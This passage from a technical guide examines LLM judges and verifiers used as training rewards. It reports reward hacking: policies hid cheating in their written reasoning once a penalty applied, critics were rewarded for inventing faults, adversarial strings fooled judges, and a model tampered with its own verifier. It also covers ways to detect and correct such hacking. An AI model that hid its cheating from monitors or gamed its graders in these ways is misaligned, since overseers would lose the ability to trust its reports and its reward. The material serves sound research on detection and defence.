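The content of the critique therefore mattered. After training on the revisions, the policy's first drafts averaged 75.96 with a critic trained once and 76.72 when the critic and policy took turns training. Three people compared the two policies' responses to 50 prompts, and the majority preferred the policy trained in turns on 36 prompts and the other policy on five. A simpler reward based only on whether the revision was better gave 75.63, so most of the improvement did not require the judge to read the critique.

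Because the judge reads the critique, the critic can also influence the judge. A persuasive account of a minor weakness could make it seem important and a small edit look like a real improvement. The judge is instructed to consider whether the weakness matters, but it makes that decision alone. The critic could also learn to request changes that are easy to make and easy to notice, such as adding a character.

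A critic also has an incentive to invent faults when a response is already good. Its reward depends on an improvement, so it gains little by correctly finding nothing to fix, but it may score highly if it reports a plausible fault and the policy "fixes" it. The method does remove the policy's incentive to write a poor first draft to leave room for improvement. The policy trains away from its first drafts, so it would gain nothing by making them worse.

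The same judge also supplies the critic's reward and selects the policy's training pairs. If it favors ornate prose, for example, the critic and policy could both learn to exploit this. To test for quirks of this judge, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions. The two judges agreed on 77.9% of the pairs in which both had a preference. But the critiques behind those revisions came from an untrained critic, so the test does not show whether the judges would still agree after training. The human preferences are better evidence that the gains were real, at least over three rounds.

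### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a grader can read that reasoning too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the policy's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task as intended.

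Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the policy mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty made the policy mention hacking less.

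If there were 100 hacks at the start and their number grew by 26%, those the policy's reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell from 89 to 80. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have found fewer hacks, although the policy was hacking more. At the end, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks.

GRPO's advantage calculation shows why a policy has an incentive to hide shortcuts. Suppose a policy makes four attempts at a coding task. One fails and earns 0, and another solves the task and earns 1. The other two pass the tests by a shortcut. One of these mentions the shortcut in its reasoning and earns 0.5 after a 0.5 penalty, while the other doesn't mention it and earns 1. The advantages are −1.51 for the failure and −0.30 for the mentioned shortcut. The real solution and the unmentioned shortcut both get +0.90,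 so training reinforces them equally.

The Google run was small and not part of any production model, but OpenAI had seen a similar effect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized a coding agent when its reasoning showed that it intended to cheat. Under strong enough training pressure, the agent kept cheating but hid its intention.

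In both cases, the policy could satisfy the critic by changing what it wrote about its behavior, which was easier than changing the behavior. Google gives its run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer can still have a critic read the reasoning for warning signs, but those signs become less reliable once the critic's verdict affects the reward.

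## Testing a judge before use and watching it during training

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 150 verifiers for robots and finds three ways of checking one: compare its verdicts with human labels, search for inputs that it scores wrongly, or train a policy on it and see how well the policy performs. Training a policy takes far more resources than the other two checks, so it makes sense to leave it until last. The tests below start with the least demanding and assume that the judge has already passed the cycle and tie tests described earlier.

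### Answers that should always fail

An auditor can begin by testing the judge on answers that no reasonable reader would accept, such as an empty answer, a lone punctuation mark, an opening phrase with nothing after it, one stock paragraph repeated for every question, and a good answer to a different question. The off-topic answer tests whether the judge rewards good writing without checking that it fits the question. Nobody has to label these answers, since every acceptance is a false positive.

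A fixed list of triggers will miss those that work on only one judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an attack that searches a judge's likely outputs for strings that make it accept wrong answers. The strings worked more than 90% of the time for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic additions to an answer worked 27.5% to 58% of the time on judges built from Llama models, and at most 23% on those built from Qwen and Gemma models.

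If the judge accepts none of the answers, the number of trials limits what the auditor can conclude. With a true false positive rate of r, the chance of no acceptance in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 10 trials without an error, the judge could still be rewarding 26% of bad answers. After 300 the rate could be 1%, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1%. At a rate of 1%, a policy that writes 200,000 bad answers during training would receive about 2,000 undeserved rewards. The trials also have to be independent, because 300 calls on the same empty answer test little more than one call does. The bound covers only the kinds of answer that the auditor tried.

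Passing such tests is a minimum. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) argues for separate evidence that a judge is useful for its particular purpose. In its 102-item study, the judge passed every test on cloned answers but missed both strict thresholds for usefulness.

### Edits that should and should not change the verdict

The next step is to edit real answers and see how the verdicts change. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool from the RAND Corporation that does this with a language model. Some of its edits should change the verdict, such as rewriting a compliant answer so that it breaks the rules. Edits such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing, or expanding an answer without adding facts should leave the verdict the same.

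They tested the tool on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, none of which is current. On two of the benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judges mainly give a yes/no verdict on whether an answer is harmful. The third, PERSUADE, consists of school essays scored from 1 to 6. The table shows how often, on average, the four judges gave the expected verdict.

| Edit | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
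|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Layout changed (three versions) | 78% | 56% | 43% |
| Paraphrased | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Made longer | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Correct verdict reversed | 50% | 63% | – |

These figures are easy to misread because they count how often the judges gave the expected verdict, not how often an edit changed the verdict. On the essays, the judges gave the expected score to only 38% of exact copies, so layout cannot be the reason they got just 43% right after a layout change. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more damage than paraphrasing, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing did more damage. An auditor should also score the unedited answers and report how many verdicts each edit changed.

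The bottom row is the most worrying because the judges were right half the time, no better than guessing, when an edit reversed the correct verdict on FORTRESS. Each judge graded only about ten answers per test, so the figures are rough.

Larger tests are affordable, since the judge calls for all the FORTRESS tests cost about $0.13 with Llama 4 Maverick and $1.60 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, based on the researchers' cost figures. Human review is the main expense. When the tool inserted violations into 16 transcripts of AI agents at work, reviewers had to correct 14 of them. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, then missed five of the 16 violations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged four of 16 transcripts that followed the rules.

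### Fuzzing the verifier

Fuzzing is a standard way to test software by generating many odd inputs and recording which ones the software mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers for maths answers, code and tool calls (structured commands that a model sends to other software). The fuzzer alters answers in ways that should make them fail, then runs the verifier and a stricter version of it on each. Any answer that the verifier accepts but the stricter version rejects points to a possible fault.

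Ray started with deliberately faulty verifiers and added one check at a time:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted at first | Still accepted after each added check |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: accepts the right number anywhere in the text | 100 of 120 | Marked final answer: 28. No contradictory answers: 28. Tight numerical tolerance: 0 |
| Tool calls: checks only that required fields exist | 437 of 500 | Tool name: 374. Field values: 187. No extra fields: 124. No duplicates: 62. Exact format: 0 |
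| Code: accepts the expected text if the program prints it | 55 of 100 | Correct return value: 26. Hidden tests: 0 |

The high starting rates don't measure how common such faults usually are, because Ray added the faults. The table is more useful as a list of checks to try. The check for contradictory answers removed nothing, but it might have removed something if the checks had been run in a different order.

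Ray also tested existing tools, including math-verify, a widely used maths checker, which accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. All ten contained the right value somewhere in the text but no marked final answer, so accepting them is an error only if the developer asked the policy to mark its final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 faulty tool calls because it could not read any of them. A report that left out reading failures would show this as a perfect result.

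Faults like these are easy to find by trial and error. In 94 of 100 trials, a simple search through a fixed pool of answer templates needed at most two tries to find a wrong maths answer that the faulty verifier accepted, and it needed no more than four in any trial. The same method works on a learned judge if the auditor alters answers in ways that suit the task, such as deleting a required step or adding a confident claim that the answer is correct.

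### Flagging unreliable single verdicts

Some answers are harder to judge than others. Gupta and Kumar turn each of a judge's scores into a set of plausible human scores, using a technique called split conformal prediction:

1. Collect n answers that both people and the judge have scored from 1 to 5.
2. Calculate the distance between the two scores for each answer, and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
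3. For 90% coverage, take the distance at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new answer, include every score within that threshold of the judge's score.

With 99 answers, the threshold is the 90th smallest distance. If that distance is 1, a judge's score of 3 becomes the set {2, 3, 4}, and a score of 5 becomes {4, 5}. On average, at least 90% of these sets will contain the human score if the new answers come from the same source as the original 99.

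Gupta and Kumar suggest accepting a verdict if its set contains at most two scores and considering human review if it contains all five. On their news summaries, the sets averaged about three scores for relevance but between 4.5 and 5 for fluency and factual consistency, so the judges' scores on those two criteria carried almost no information about individual summaries.

The sets are much less useful for comparing two verdicts on the same criterion. Their size depends only on the threshold and the score, so every answer scored 3 gets the same set, however hard it was to judge. With a threshold of 1, the suggested rule also accepts every score of 5, including one that a policy earned with an exploit. Across all the data, set size correlated with the judge's actual error at 0.58, but within single criteria the correlation ranged from −0.01 to 0.34.

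One possible improvement is to score each answer several times and divide its distance by the spread of those scores, plus a small constant in case the scores are identical. If the threshold is 1.5, an answer with a spread of 0.4 gets a margin of 0.6 points on either side, while a spread of 2 gives a margin of 3. An auditor would still need to recalibrate during training, since the policy's new answers no longer come from the same distribution as the original sample.

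### A trial selection

Before using a judge as a reward, a developer can have it choose among several of the policy's answers to the same prompt, then check the choices against trusted labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) tested a judge this way on a model that turns pictures of tables into HTML, a task where a program can measure accuracy exactly. The model wrote eight versions of each table, revising after feedback from the judge. On 476 financial tables, the first versions had an average accuracy of 0.792 out of 1. Always choosing the most accurate version would have raised this average by 0.019, but the judge's choices lowered it by 0.006, even with ties going to the earliest version. The judge gave equal scores to between 37.5% and 49.1% of pairs of different versions, depending on the dataset.

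Accuracy on labelled answers is a rougher guide. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

### Choosing the reference

Adding models to a reference panel helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges carry about two effective votes, a figure that comes from a May 2026 experiment. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families and calculated how strongly each pair's errors were correlated. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation r among k judges into a number of independent votes:

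effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

On 1,000 answer pairs from RewardBench, the correlation r was 0.44, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 independent votes. At the same correlation, three judges count as 1.6 votes and five as 1.8. Adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

The formula describes how much noise a panel averages away, so it does not mean that nine judges are only as accurate as two. But the panel was less accurate than its best member: its majority vote was right on 92.7% of the pairs, compared with 95.5% for that member. A developer needs labels to find out which member is best.

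Unanimous verdicts are also less reliable than they seem. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts went against the majority of 100 human annotators. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have. Some of these items are ambiguous, so not every mismatch is a clear mistake.

Using models from different companies lowered the correlation between judges only slightly. On the sentence test, it averaged about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason first raised the overall average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Human labels are a better addition, since Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on tests of this kind.

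A strong new model isn't necessarily a good reference either. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept 92 pairs on which they felt strongly. A human expert would match the resulting labels an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 matched them only 60% of the time.

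With 92 pairs, a score of 60% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 50% to 70%, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. A developer should test a new reference on labelled pairs before switching to it. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model used few tokens and had no web search. More effort might raise both scores.

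### Why the verifier's record cannot reveal gaming

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026), Moya, Thornley and Lin proved that a developer cannot tell whether the policy is gaming the verifier, even from a record of every prompt, answer, verdict and update during training.

In a thought experiment, two training runs have the same prompts, verifier, starting policy and random choices, but every accepted answer is correct in one run and half are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both runs, so the updates and records are identical. A monitor that reads only the record must therefore raise an alarm in both runs or in neither.

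The same argument limits any attempt to fix the problem using only the record. Suppose the accepted answers fall into two groups, one correct and one wrong. Swapping which group is correct changes nothing in the record, so a method that suppresses the wrong group in one case will suppress the correct group in the other.

The proof assumes that the monitor knows nothing else about the task. A person who knows that a question needs a number can see that an empty answer is wrong. Similarly, answer length is informative only to someone who knows roughly how long a good answer should be.

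The reward can rise while the number of correct answers falls. If the verifier accepts 60% of answers and 20% of those are wrong, 48% of all answers are both accepted and correct. If it later accepts 80% but half of those are wrong, only 40% are both accepted and correct. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts can also become more common, because the larger their share of accepted answers, the more they influence the next update. In small simulations, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell from the beginning when 50% were.

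### What a few trusted audits add

An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate h, the direction in which changing the policy's weights would most increase accepted errors. The verifier's rewards give g, the direction that would most increase acceptance. The simplest correction subtracts a multiple of h from each update, but this can also reduce acceptance of correct answers. Their method, projected audit correction, first removes the part of h that lies along g:

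corrected update = g − λ × (h − (g·h / g·g) × g)

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. The corrected update increases acceptance as fast as g alone would, at least for a small step. The analysis assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. The accepted answers are then all the correct ones plus some errors, so at a given acceptance rate, any reduction in errors becomes an equal gain in correct answers.

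Take a toy policy with only two weights, where g = (2, 0), h = (1, 1) and λ = 3. The table shows how fast each quantity changes, in arbitrary units:

| Update | Accepted answers | Correct answers | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's reward only: (2, 0) | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Simple correction: (−1, −3) | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Projected correction: (2, −3) | +4 | +5 | −1 |

The method was tested on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt also contained a hint with a correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward. The model trained for 20 rounds and wrote 320 answers in all. The table shows averages over five runs.

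| Training | Audits per run | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 0 | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO, projected correction | 293 | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, projected correction | 72 | 99.5% | 95.2% |

When only a random quarter of the accepted answers were audited, each error found counted four times, to account for errors in the unaudited answers. The simple correction ended at 98.4% correct with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter audited, slightly better than the projected version, so most of the benefit came from the audits. The projected version improved faster, reaching 85.0% after five rounds with full auditing, compared with 65.6% for the simple correction.

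Auditing was unusually likely to work on this task because the main exploit was obvious and common from the start, the labels were perfect, and 72 audits covered more than a fifth of everything the model wrote. If instead only 1% of accepted answers used an exploit, 72 random audits would miss it about half the time.

### Signals to watch

Several cheaper signals can help a developer decide when to spend money on audits.

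| Signal | Detects | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel gap: judge's acceptance rate minus the reference's, on the same new answers | Reward that the reference does not confirm | Errors that the judge and reference share; gaps in the rubric | Calls to stronger models at each check |
| Human audits of accepted answers | Exploits that fool every model | Rare exploits | Minutes of expert time per answer |
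| Answer length | Padding, empty answers | Exploits of normal length | Almost nothing |
| Verdict frequencies | Sudden jumps, collapse into one verdict | Whether a rise comes from better answers or from gaming | Almost nothing |
| Share of uniform groups | Loss of training signal | Whether the shared verdict is right | Almost nothing |
| Anchor items | A change in the judge | Any change in the policy | A few hundred judge calls at each check |

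For rubric training, the self-internalization gap described earlier is another signal that needs no judge.

Anchor items are answers that never change. The developer stores the judge's verdicts on them before training and has the judge grade them again at each check. If the verdicts change more than usual, the judge has changed, perhaps because the provider updated the model or someone edited the prompt. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) studies this problem using judges that include four releases of one model, MiniMax-M2 to M2.7.

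The alarm level for anchors depends on the judge's normal noise. If 3% of verdicts usually change between runs, about six of 200 anchor verdicts will change at each check, and 14 or more will change in only about 0.3% of checks. The reference needs its own anchors because a change in the reference can also create a gap between it and the judge.

Reading answers side by side can reveal habits that are hard to spot in a single answer. Gupta and Joshi describe using a language model to detect cheating by coding agents. Its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it compared ten attempts at once, but it was still poor at detecting subtler cheats.

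### Responding to an alarm

The simplest response is to stop training and keep the checkpoint that the reference scores highest. The highest score among many checkpoints overstates that checkpoint's quality, so the developer should score it again on new prompts. Stopping gives up any further improvement, which may be small by then.

Repairing the judge is worthwhile when the developer can identify the exploit. The developer can retrain a learned judge on that exploit, but others may still work, so it is best to search again before resuming training. Faults in grading programs can be cheap to fix. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated process that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. They also cite improvements to graders for software agents that cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

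Replacing the judge makes more sense when its errors have no common cause, though a more accurate judge may not produce a much better policy. In one comparison in the survey, a learned verifier was far more accurate than a rule-based checker, but the policy trained with the verifier was only 0.8 points better.

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can instead correct the rewards:

corrected reward = (reward − false positive rate) / J

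With the false positive rate of 30% and the J of 0.6 from the earlier example, the correction gives an accepted answer a reward of 1.17 and a rejected one −0.5, so correct answers average 1 and wrong ones 0. In GRPO, the developer has to apply such a correction after calculating the advantages, because that calculation would otherwise cancel it. In one study with real verifiers, noise corrections improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points. These corrections assume fixed error rates, but the rates would change as an exploit spread. Gupta and Joshi found no test of the corrections against errors that a policy can exploit.

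Researchers can also use a model's internal activity to detect cheating and penalize it during training. In the survey's experiment with a policy that could edit its own verifier, they found a pattern of activity that accompanied cheating, then reduced the advantage of attempts that showed it. Phi-4-mini's tampering rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

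### An invented run

Suppose a developer trains a policy to answer questions about a software manual, with a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer. Before training, the verifier accepted none of 300 answers that should always fail, 88 of 100 good answers, and 12 of 100 bad ones. Every 50 steps, the policy answers the same 200 held-out questions, and both the verifier and a reference model grade the answers. The developer has decided in advance to pause if their scores differ by more than 10 points.

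| Step | Verifier accepts | Reference accepts | Gap | Median length | Uniform groups | Anchors changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 43% | 3 points | 210 words | 22% | 5 of 200 |
| 50 | 55% | 51% | 4 points | 215 words | 24% | 7 of 200 |
| 100 | 63% | 57% | 6 points | 220 words | 29% | 4 of 200 |
| 150 | 74% | 58% | 16 points | 224 words | 41% | 6 of 200 |

At step 150 the developer pauses the run. The verifier accepted 38 answers that the reference rejected, and the reference accepted six that the verifier rejected, so the true gap between their acceptance rates is probably between 10 and 22 points. The anchors show only the usual noise, which suggests that the policy has changed rather than the verifier. Answer length has barely changed, so the policy probably isn't padding its answers.

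Two people then check 60 accepted answers from step 100 and 60 from step 150. They find 7 bad answers in the first sample and 15 in the second. The share of all answers that are both accepted and good is therefore about 56% at both steps (63% × 53/60 at step 100 and 74% × 45/60 at step 150). The reward rises by 11 points with no sign of more good answers, although a change of several points could go undetected in samples this small.

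Eleven of the 15 bad answers cite a nonexistent section of the manual. To test whether such citations cause the verifier to accept bad answers, the developer adds one to each of 100 rejected answers, and the verifier then accepts 41 of them. When the developer instead adds a neutral sentence of the same length, the verifier accepts six.

The first repair is a program that rejects any answer citing a section that does not exist. This blocks the fake citations, but when the developer adds real, irrelevant section numbers to the same 100 answers, the verifier accepts 19. The second repair puts the text of each cited section into the verifier's prompt. The verifier then accepts five of those 100 answers, about as many as with the neutral sentence. It still accepts 87 of the 100 good answers.

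Fake citations appeared in 3% of answers at step 100 and 19% at step 150, so the developer resumes from step 100. Fifty steps later, the verifier accepts 66% of answers and the reference accepts 62%. In a new audit, five of 60 accepted answers are bad, so about 61% of all answers are both accepted and good. The developer lets the run continue. If the gap had opened again because of a different trick, it would have been better to stop and keep the policy from step 100.
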